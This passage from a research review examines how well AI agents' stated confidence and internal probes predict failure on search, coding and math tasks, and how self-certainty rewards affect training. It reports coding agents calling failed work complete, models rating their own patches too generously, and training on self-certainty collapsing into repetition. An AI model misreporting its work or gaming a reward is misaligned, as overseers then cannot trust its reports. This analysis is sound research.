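Li and colleagues think that this is the main reason early confidence predicts so little. In one run, the agent's early doubt was about searches it later abandoned. It had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. The fourth search combined the clues and led to the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and the agent's final confidence was 95%.

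The researchers counted these switches by searching for phrases like "let me try a different approach". In 200 runs checked by hand, this method made almost no false detections but missed about a quarter of the real switches.

| Test | Runs with at least one switch | Average switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 87% | 8.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 70% | 4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 1.3 |

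In the five steps before the last switch, the rank correlation between confidence and success was weaker than 0.15 for every model and test. Five steps after the switch, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run when the run succeeded, and 6 points lower when it failed.

Hard questions could produce this pattern by causing both more switches and less informative confidence. To check this, Li and colleagues split the BrowseComp questions into three groups by how many of GLM-4.7's eight attempts succeeded. Across the three groups, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it.

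This check also helps show how much of the final AUROC of 0.85 reflects only question difficulty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separated the effect of difficulty for a small agent on household tasks. Over the first three steps, the agent's confidence ranked tasks by difficulty with an AUROC of 0.825, but it ranked attempts at the same task with an AUROC of only 0.606. The high values within Li and colleagues' difficulty groups suggest that late confidence in research runs also reflects how the particular attempt went.

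The evidence that path switching is the cause is weaker. Steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, where the agent has more evidence anyway. Switches were also much rarer on Humanity's Last Exam than on BrowseComp, yet GLM-4.7's AUROC partway through was between 0.56 and 0.62 on all three tests. But the restriction to runs of at least 11 steps may have removed many runs without switches. Checking whether early confidence predicts the outcome in long runs without a switch would be a cleaner test.

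A comparison with TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in which agents type commands into a computer, gives some further support. Commands change files, so an agent can't drop an approach as freely as it can drop a search. Agents switched approaches in only half of the runs. For the three models tested, AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through a run and 0.79 to 0.87 by the end. But search and terminal tasks also differ in other ways, such as how soon a mistake becomes visible.

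### Restarting after a doubtful answer

For someone deciding which runs to redo, the share of failures that fall below a confidence threshold matters more than AUROC. Li and colleagues report this share and the failure rate among runs below the threshold, both averaged over all models and tests. The overall failure rate was 62%.

| Point in the run | Confidence threshold | Share of all failures below it | Failure rate below it |
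|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 62% | 68% |
| Halfway | 90% | 96% | 64% |
| End | 80% | 46% | 95% |
| End | 90% | 76% | 88% |

If 1,000 runs matched these averages, redoing every run that ended with confidence below 90% would mean redoing about 535, of which 471 had failed. Of the 465 answers accepted, about 149, or roughly a third, would be wrong. With a threshold of 80%, nearly half of the accepted answers would be wrong. Halfway through the runs, the 90% threshold would flag about 930 of the 1,000, so it would hardly narrow them down.

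In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), an agent stops and reconsiders its action whenever its stated confidence in a step falls below a threshold. In *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), the agent finishes its attempt first, then starts again if its final confidence is low. In one version, the agent gets its earlier answers when it restarts and is told to find a different one.

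Li and colleagues ran both methods with two models on their three tests, allowing up to ten attempts for restarts. With a similar total number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy in all six combinations of model and test. This is good evidence for using restarts in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because starting over also helps in a different way from reconsidering one action.

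Ou and colleagues' own results show more clearly what confidence adds to repeated attempts. They compared restarts with a majority vote over ten attempts, which makes no use of confidence:

| Model and test | One attempt | Vote over ten attempts | Restart from scratch | Restart, avoiding earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | 33.8% | 47.5% | 52.1% (3.8 attempts) | 54.5% (3.9) |
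| gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp-zh | 38.0% | 50.5% | 51.6% (2.3) | 54.0% (2.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | 29.5% | 36.7% | 41.3% (5.7) | 41.8% (5.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp-zh | 51.1% | 59.9% | 59.2% (3.4) | 54.3% (3.7) |

Restarting from scratch matched or beat the vote, or came within a point of it, with well under ten attempts on average. Telling the agent to avoid its earlier answers hurt in the last row, where DeepSeek's first answer was right about half the time. An agent that doubts a right answer and then has to give a different one will probably give a wrong one.

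An agent's behaviour may show that a run is failing before its stated confidence does. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the warnings. The study tested only one agent on one benchmark, and the model monitoring it was stronger than the agent.

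### Estimates before, during and after coding

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent must change a real software project so that it passes hidden tests. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Separate agents, built on the same model as the agent doing the task, gave the confidence estimates. They could read files but couldn't run code or tests.

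Before the work began, the estimating agent saw only the task and the project. During the work it saw the record of the run so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In one version of the final review, the agent was told to look for faults before giving its estimate. Each cell below gives the average estimated chance of success, then the AUROC.

| Stage | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
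|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| 25% of the run | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| 50% of the run | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| 75% of the run | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| Ordinary review of the patch | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Review that looks for faults | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

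Almost every average estimate was far too high. Gemini's estimates before the work were so close to 100% that they hardly distinguished one task from another. After an ordinary review, 72% of the failed tasks had an estimate of at least 70%, so checking only the patches with lower estimates would have missed most of the failures.

Kaddour and colleagues emphasise that, for all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks better than an ordinary review did, although the reviewer had more information. The differences are only 0.02 to 0.09, much smaller than the margins of error with 22 to 35 successes per model. For GPT, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. They suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task, but it is safer to conclude that seeing the patch gave no clear benefit.

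The agents' confidence fell during the run, but about as much on tasks they solved as on tasks they failed. Claude's fell by 46 points on tasks it solved and 38 on tasks it failed. Its average confidence then rose from 17% three quarters of the way through the run to 61% for the finished patch. Confidence seems to have depended more on whether the work looked complete than on whether it was correct.

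### What looking for faults changed

Asking the reviewer to look for faults lowered the average estimate for every model. It cut calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also reduced the share of failed tasks that received an estimate of at least 70% from 72% to 45%. The review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

Since most patches failed, lowering every estimate would have improved calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell on successful and failed patches. GPT's fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the new prompt only made it more pessimistic. Gemini's fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These gaps would mean that both models got better at distinguishing successes from failures, but neither gap was statistically significant.

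One failed patch shows what a useful review looks like. The patch was meant to make a book identifier appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online catalogue. The ordinary reviewer thought the one-line addition was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for faults followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it a 25% chance.

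For GPT, recalibrating the ordinary estimates worked far better than the new prompt, with a calibration error of 0.01. But the original estimates ranked patches only slightly better than chance, so the recalibrated ones would be little help in choosing which patches to check.

A test for favouritism had GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both rated GPT's patches higher. This may be because GPT's patches were better, since it solved more of the 100 tasks.

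### Why the ranking was good in one study and poor in the other

The research agents were also overconfident at the end of their runs, with an average confidence of 65% and a success rate of 31%. ECE was 0.342, exactly the difference between these two figures before rounding. They can match only if no confidence group was underconfident. This kind of overconfidence doesn't necessarily lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

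Ou and colleagues found that BrowseComp answers with confidence below 70% were almost never right, but even among those with confidence between 90% and 94%, at most 53% were right.

The studies differ mainly in how well confidence ranked correct work above incorrect work, with an average AUROC of 0.85 for finished research and between 0.51 and 0.58 for an ordinary review of finished code. Coding alone can't explain the gap, because the agents on TerminalBench reached 0.79 to 0.87. Those agents judged their own work and had seen the results of their commands, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the code.

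Having a separate reviewer is unlikely to be the problem. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated their own patches too generously in the conversation that produced them, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.99 in a new conversation. The ban on running code is a more likely cause, although neither study tested it directly.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to estimate their own chances of success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software tasks. All ten models were overconfident, though most ranked their chances better than at random. Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while the separate agent watching Claude Opus 4.5 grew less confident. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that an agent doing the work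 and an observer can draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of progress.

The two main studies have no model in common, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the models. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, allow a partial comparison because they tested Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models in the research study, on simulated customer service. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 on airline tasks and 0.52 on retail tasks, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 at the end of the research runs. The customer-service figures are noisy, since random scores gave 0.44 and 0.47 instead of 0.5, but the drop is too large for noise alone to explain. Evidently, a model's confidence can separate successes from failures well on one kind of task but not on another.

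The tasks also differ in how much evidence of success an agent can see. A BrowseComp answer must fit several clues, so an agent that finds a page matching them all has strong evidence for its answer, and one that finds no such page has reason to doubt it. A patch can look right and pass the tests the agent thought of, but the hidden tests may check something else.

Current coding agents still often report failed work as complete. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, tasks in which each step built on the agent's own earlier code. They didn't ask for a probability, but an agent's final report can be read as a yes-or-no statement of confidence. Agents reported the work complete and mentioned no shortcomings on 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. Treated as a two-level confidence score, these reports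 have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.73 − 0.52)/2, or about 0.61.

The reports were more informative for some models than for others. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of all its steps, but 26% of the steps it reported complete without naming a problem. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 86% and 82%.

Zeng and colleagues trace many of the false reports to tests that share the agent's own misunderstanding of the task. In successful runs, agents more often checked their work against something independent, such as the original program or an official test suite. *FeatureArc* (2026) found that agents' own tests were a weak guide to correctness. Among attempts at the same stage of a coding task, 52.9% passed the hidden tests when the agent's own last test had passed, compared with 47.9% when it had failed.

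## Errors inside a chain of reasoning, and signals inside the model

A coding agent's final report covers the whole job, so it can't show whether the agent was uncertain when it made a mistake. Math problems are better for studying this because a model writes its solution in short steps, and a grader can usually identify the first wrong one.

### Stated confidence at the wrong step

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) collected 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems from four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step, the model stated its confidence that the step was right and its confidence that everything so far was right. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step without seeing either number. In a check on 100 solutions with known errors, it picked the correct step in 85. Theron kept only problems that a model solved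 in 15% to 85% of its attempts, which left 2,017 attempts with a located error.

The table uses the confidence that every step so far was right. AUROC compares steps at the same position in different solutions, and every step from the first error onward counts as wrong.

| Model | Located errors | Confidence at the first error | Average confidence in error-free attempts | AUROC | Errors where confidence fell by 10 points or more |
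|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 489 | 95.1% | 95.5% | 0.537 | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 701 | 97.2% | 99.3% | 0.561 | 8.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 761 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.525 | 0.8% |
| Phi-4 | 66 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.500 | 0.0% |

Even Llama's occasional drops in confidence were a poor sign of an error, since they also occurred at 4.1% of matched steps in error-free attempts. When Theron pooled steps from all positions, stated confidence had an AUROC of at most 0.60. The step number alone reached 0.69 to 0.74, because later steps are more likely to follow an error. Mistakes by the grader can't explain the flat scores, because confidence was just as high on the steps before and after the one the grader picked as the error.

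The models' stated confidence scores were so close to 100% that they barely varied, which made them useless for finding errors. The models' internal computation could still contain a sign of the error that the scores didn't reflect.

### What inserted doubt did

Theron also cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, inserted a confidence of either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. Theron did the same after correct steps at similar positions. In one version, the prompt told the model to re-examine its earlier steps whenever its confidence was below 50%. Each cell gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer, first with 95% inserted and then with 10%.

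| Model | Wrong step | Wrong step, told to re-examine | Correct step | Correct step, told to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2%, 27.5% | 23.0%, 38.0% | 92.6%, 89.1% | 89.8%, 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6%, 20.8% | 16.6%, 32.5% | 81.8%, 68.8% | 76.2%, 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7%, 8.4% | 6.9%, 9.4% | 69.7%, 62.1% | 69.3%, 58.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0%, 24.5% | 3.5%, 38.5% | 93.8%, 75.7% | 90.3%, 81.2% |

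Doubt helped all four models after a wrong step and hurt them after a correct one, by up to 22.8 points for Llama. Theron concludes that the models can respond to doubt but can't tell when it is warranted. The continuations support this. With 10% inserted and the instruction to re-examine, Llama used words such as "wait" or "recalculate" in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a correct one. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%. The inserted number evidently triggered the rethinking whether or not the step was wrong.

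A separate monitor that inserted doubt would face the same trade-off as the help that Vasudev and colleagues studied. If Δ<sub>wrong</sub> is the gain after wrong steps and Δ<sub>correct</sub> is the loss after correct ones, the share of its alarms that must be real is at least

$$\pi^{*} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{correct}}}{\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + \Delta_{\text{correct}}}$$

For Llama with the instruction, this is 22.8/(15.9 + 22.8), or 59%. The requirement ranged from 21% for Phi-4 to 81% for Mistral.

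These thresholds are probably somewhat too low, because Theron measured the gains against an inserted 95%, whereas a real monitor would either insert doubt or leave the model's own number in place. Without the instruction, Mistral solved 6.6% of problems after a wrong step when it kept its own number, so doubt added only 1.8 points, compared with 3.7 over the inserted 95%. If the loss after correct steps stays the same, Mistral's threshold rises from 67% to about 81%. A monitor that checks every step could also raise a false alarm at any of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, it would interrupt 23% of solutions before they reached an error at the sixth step.

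### Probes and planted errors

To look for signs of an error that stated confidence misses, researchers use probes. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that takes such a list, **h**, and estimates the probability of an error:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)$$

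The function σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights **w** and the constant *b* to examples labelled as right or wrong, and leave the model unchanged. This training gives a probe an advantage over stated confidence, which usually comes from a model that has not been trained this way on the task. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain useful information, which the model may not use.

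In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in arithmetic problems of two to four steps by replacing one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or using the wrong operation. They then compared the model's activations on the same problem with and without the planted error. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and ran one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

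The probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997. The best of six measures based on token probabilities reached 0.57 to 0.69. Stated confidence was almost always at one end of the scale or the other, and the error rate was about the same at both ends. Testing the probes on entirely new problems changed their AUROC by at most 0.003. When Goel and colleagues left one type of error out of the training data, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91.

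However, much of this may come from the text itself. A probe scored about 0.91 using the average of the activations at layer 0, where the model has only looked up a fixed list of numbers for each token. This suggests that many of the planted errors could be detected from the digits and words alone. The more relevant baseline for the best probes is therefore 0.91, and the model's own processing adds much less over that baseline. Planted errors may also be easier to detect than the model's own, since whatever caused the model to make a mistake may also make that mistake harder to detect.

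The same probes did not help predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53. This is less surprising than the gap suggests, because Goel and colleagues had trained the probes to detect a planted error, and every solution in this comparison contained one. A probe trained on final answers might do better. The test was also small. The published accuracies are consistent with 86 problems, and the models solved at most 27 of them without a planted error, so there were at most 27 correct answers that a planted error could have made wrong. With so few cases, the AUROC has a margin of error of at least 0.13.

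### A model's verdict on its own answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that models made themselves, although on trivia questions without written reasoning. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again, judged whether that answer was correct, and gave a second answer.

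A probe of the model's activations at the line break just after the answer predicted its yes-or-no verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Stated confidence and token probability together reached 0.832. The best prediction without activations, which also used whether the answer was correct, reached 0.908. Among wrong answers alone, the probe's advantage was larger, at 0.958 against 0.715. The activations came from before the request for a verdict, so the judgement was already largely present when the answer ended.

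The figure of 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, and that verdict was often wrong. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Treated as a two-level confidence score, these verdicts have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.98 − 0.68)/2, or 0.65, for telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence reached 0.74 and token probability 0.76. Someone who checked only the answers Gemma rejected would check about 9% of all answers and find about a third of the errors.

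Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's activations predicted which errors it could correct. Of the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third became right. The probe predicted which ones, but only weakly (AUROC 0.614), while stated confidence and the other scores combined did no better than chance. The probe's advantage remained after they accounted for how likely Gemma was to know each answer.

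They also tested whether the model used the information at the line break. Replacing the input for the answer's tokens with averages removed nearly all of Gemma's ability to judge its answers. Restoring the original activations at the line break in one layer brought back about 74% of that ability. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the activations can change the model's judgment. Averaging out the line break alone had almost no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

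### The model's own errors in reasoning

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about hidden knowledge, that models detect their own errors while expressing confidence in them. Yuan and colleagues trained a probe on one model's solutions to 100 mathematics problems and tested it on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe told wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples, 0.676 for token probability and 0.674 for stated confidence. The model's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

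But a probe can also score well by recognising hard problems. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by generating five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They report the gap in probe scores as Cohen's *d*, which the last column converts to an AUROC, assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Model | AUROC across problems | Problems with both right and wrong solutions | Cohen's *d* on the same problem | Approximate AUROC on the same problem |
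|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.953 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.737 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.762 | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.811 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.852 | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The individual values are rough because there are few problems, but most of the high AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B seems to come from differences between problems. Consistent with this, the probe helped only a little when it chose among 12 of the model's solutions to each problem. Its choices were right on 62% of problems, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer, and at least one of the 12 was right on 88%. The figure of 0.953 may also be too high, since a test on 89 solutions from the same model gave only 0.800.

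Yuan and colleagues' probe detected signs of trouble as early as the first reasoning step, scoring 0.787 there, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on word frequencies. They take the difference as proof that the model conceals what it knows, but a better text classifier might close much of that gap. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger classifier 11 features of the full text, such as how often the model checked its work or went back. This classifier scored 0.78 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.77 on the 8-billion version, while their probe scored 0.81 on both.

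Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether activations reveal where a solution goes wrong. They had the model continue from many points in each wrong solution, up to 16 times per point. If continuations succeeded up to a certain step but almost never after it, that step had ruined the solution. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe assigned at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of these ruined solutions, but to only 47% of the wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued at every point. A second probe with different training reversed this ordering, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

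In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's estimate was lower at the step that ruined the solution than at other steps in similar positions. But no single probe located that step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone. The activations therefore contained some trace of the failure but did not reliably mark where it happened.

### The course of uncertainty during a solution

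Token probabilities can be more informative when researchers track them over a whole solution. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty at every token in three ways: entropy; *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the chosen token; and an estimate of how much *p* would change if the model's parameters were slightly different.

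They applied each measure to both the next token and the eventual answer, which gave six curves. They summarised each curve by its average near the start, middle and end, its overall slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier used these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was right. The table gives the classifier's AUROC, followed by the AUROC of self-certainty, an existing score that measures how far, on average, the model's predictions are from an even spread of probability over all tokens.

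| Model | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (ProntoQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783, 0.491 | 0.799, 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758, 0.566 | 0.550, 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807, 0.689 | 0.519, 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.786, 0.703 | 0.672, 0.615 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727, 0.728 | 0.657, 0.611 |

Uncertainty usually fell more steeply in solutions that ended with the right answer. The shape of the uncertainty curve helped most on grade-school mathematics, while results for two models on the logic puzzles were close to chance. The comparison with self-certainty favours the new method because its classifier learned from labelled solutions to the same test, whereas self-certainty needs no training.

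The AUROC on grade-school mathematics reached 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. In the long research runs, stated confidence and other signals were weak until near the end. These results need not conflict. A grade-school problem often takes only a few hundred tokens to solve, so the 300th token may be near the end of the solution. The question also contains everything needed for the answer, while a research agent may find the decisive page late or abandon the search it was unsure about.

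A classifier can also predict failure before the model has made any error, if the first lines show that the problem is hard for the model. Grünefeld and colleagues didn't compare several solutions to the same problem, so we can't tell from their results how much of the early signal comes from the problem's difficulty.

### Self-knowledge or recognition of hard questions?

If a model had information about its own errors that other models lack, it should predict its own correctness better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which MMLU questions each of them would get right. When the input included the answer being judged, Qwen predicted both its own correctness and Llama's more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.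 When the input was only the question, neither model predicted its own correctness better than the other model did. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time.

Those two percentages are weak evidence on their own. Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting "right" every time would have done about as well. Xiao and colleagues got stronger evidence from a further experiment, in which they trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, the shared predictor, on the answers of eight models, and other copies on the answers of one model each. The shared predictor predicted Llama 3.1 8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for the copy trained only on Llama. For the larger Llama3-70B, the shared predictor scored 0.849, while that model's own probability that its answers were right, without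 extra training, scored 0.584. The shared predictor also scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, a model left out of its training.

An outside model can therefore get most of the information needed to predict correctness from the question's difficulty, its own knowledge of the answer and the answer's phrasing. This doesn't rule out that a model has some private knowledge of whether it is right, because models tend to fail on the same questions. If two models both struggle with obscure dates, activations that predict one model's failures will also predict the other's.

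Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, addressed this by examining questions that one model answered correctly and another did not. They trained probes on each model's activations from after it had read the question but before it answered. Over all questions, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. When only one of the two models was correct, probes on a model's own activations did better on factual questions, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the three main models, but not in mathematics. They suggest that success on a factual question depends on which facts a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be detected from any model's activations.

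That comparison covers forecasts made before an answer, but a model could still notice an error while making it. The fairest test compares right and wrong attempts at the same question, as Yuan and colleagues did. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that reuse the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, activations added little across questions to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Activations therefore seem to carry some information about the particular attempt, but much less than the AUROC across questions suggests.

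### Probes on new tasks

A probe trained on labels from one task may not work on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correctness generally failed on new tasks. Most pairs of probes had weights pointing in nearly unrelated directions, and probes transferred only between tasks where the directions were similar. Training on a larger mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites newer evidence that training on varied datasets together helps, but still describes transfer as difficult. Rewording a question or adding typing errors can also make a probe less reliable.

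Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe for the model's verdict that worked on trivia also worked on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their probe for which errors the model could repair did not transfer, so that signal, the weaker of the two, is also harder to use.

Predictors that read text instead of activations have a milder version of this problem. Xiao and colleagues moved their shared predictor from MMLU to trivia questions. It ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its calibration error was much higher (0.105 against 0.023). Recalibrating it with 5% of the labelled trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

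## Training models on their own confidence

If a model's more confident answers are more often right, developers can also use its confidence to train it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning normally needs an outside check, such as a reference answer for each mathematics problem or tests for each program. A reward based on the model's own confidence doesn't need these checks, which are expensive to produce and unavailable for many tasks.

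### Self-certainty as the reward

Xuandong Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the only reward. For a response *o* to a question *q*, with a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, this distance from an even spread of probability is

$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\bigl(|V|\;p(j \mid q, o_{<i})\bigr)$$

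Here |*o*| is the length of the response, and *p*(*j* | *q*, *o*<sub><*i*</sub>) is the probability of token *j* at position *i*. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. A prediction of 25% for each token scores 0. A prediction of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores 0.43, and one of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% scores 2.08.

The score depends heavily on the tokens to which the model gives almost no probability. If the model gives 49.99% to each of two tokens and 0.01% to each of the other two, it scores 3.57, even though the top two are equally likely. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work found it less biased towards long responses than entropy is. When they rewarded low entropy instead, a small model ended up repeating the same character, whatever the prompt.

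Their method, Intuitor, changes one part of GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and each solution's reward *u*ᵢ is compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and the others less likely. In ordinary GRPO, *u*ᵢ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. In Intuitor, *u*ᵢ is the solution's self-certainty. Both methods penalize the model for drifting too far from the original model.

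The main training data were 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and two programming tests, which the training didn't cover.

| Model and reward | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
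| Reference answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | 75.1% | 67.4% | 22.0% | 49.1% |
| Reference answers | 91.7% | 75.8% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| Self-certainty | 92.3% | 77.0% | 30.0% | 56.0% |

On mathematics, rewarding self-certainty gave the smaller model most of the improvement that rewarding reference answers did, and gave the larger model slightly more improvement than reference answers did. Random rewards made the smaller model much worse, so self-certainty carried useful information. Agreement among sampled answers carried at least as much, since rewarding the most common answer worked as well on MATH500 as rewarding the correct one.

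Xuandong Zhao and colleagues also conclude that training with self-certainty as the reward carries over better to programming than training with reference answers. For writing code, the evidence comes mainly from the small models. The two rewards were nearly tied at 14 billion parameters, and reference answers led by a point at 7 billion. The 15.3% accuracy also depended on the strength of the drift penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy was 8.1%, lower than before training.

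Some of the gains probably come from following the requested format better rather than from better reasoning. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from solving 0.2% of the grade-school problems to 71.1%, but its score before training was so low because it mostly produced repetitive nonsense.

### Why the improvement can stop

Suppose a model alternates between a right and a wrong answer on each of 100 problems, so its accuracy is 50%. It is more confident in the right answer on 70 problems and in the wrong one on the remaining 30. Rewarding confidence pushes it towards the answer it is more confident in, which raises accuracy to 70% without any reference answers. Accuracy can't rise further, because the reward contains no other information about which answers are right. On the other 30 problems, the model now gives the same wrong answer every time, so disagreement between samples no longer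 reveals the error.

When all the solutions to a problem reach the same answer, rewards based on a reference answer are equal, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Self-certainty rewards still differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. In a group of two, scores of 20.0 and 20.1 produce the same *A*ᵢ values as scores of 20 and 30. The model therefore keeps learning whatever raises its certainty, such as writing less or repeating itself, even if its answers get worse.

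*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) draws the same conclusion from a wider set of experiments. These rewards strengthen preferences a model already has. They helped when the model's initial confidence matched correctness, but every method eventually collapsed, whatever the training settings.

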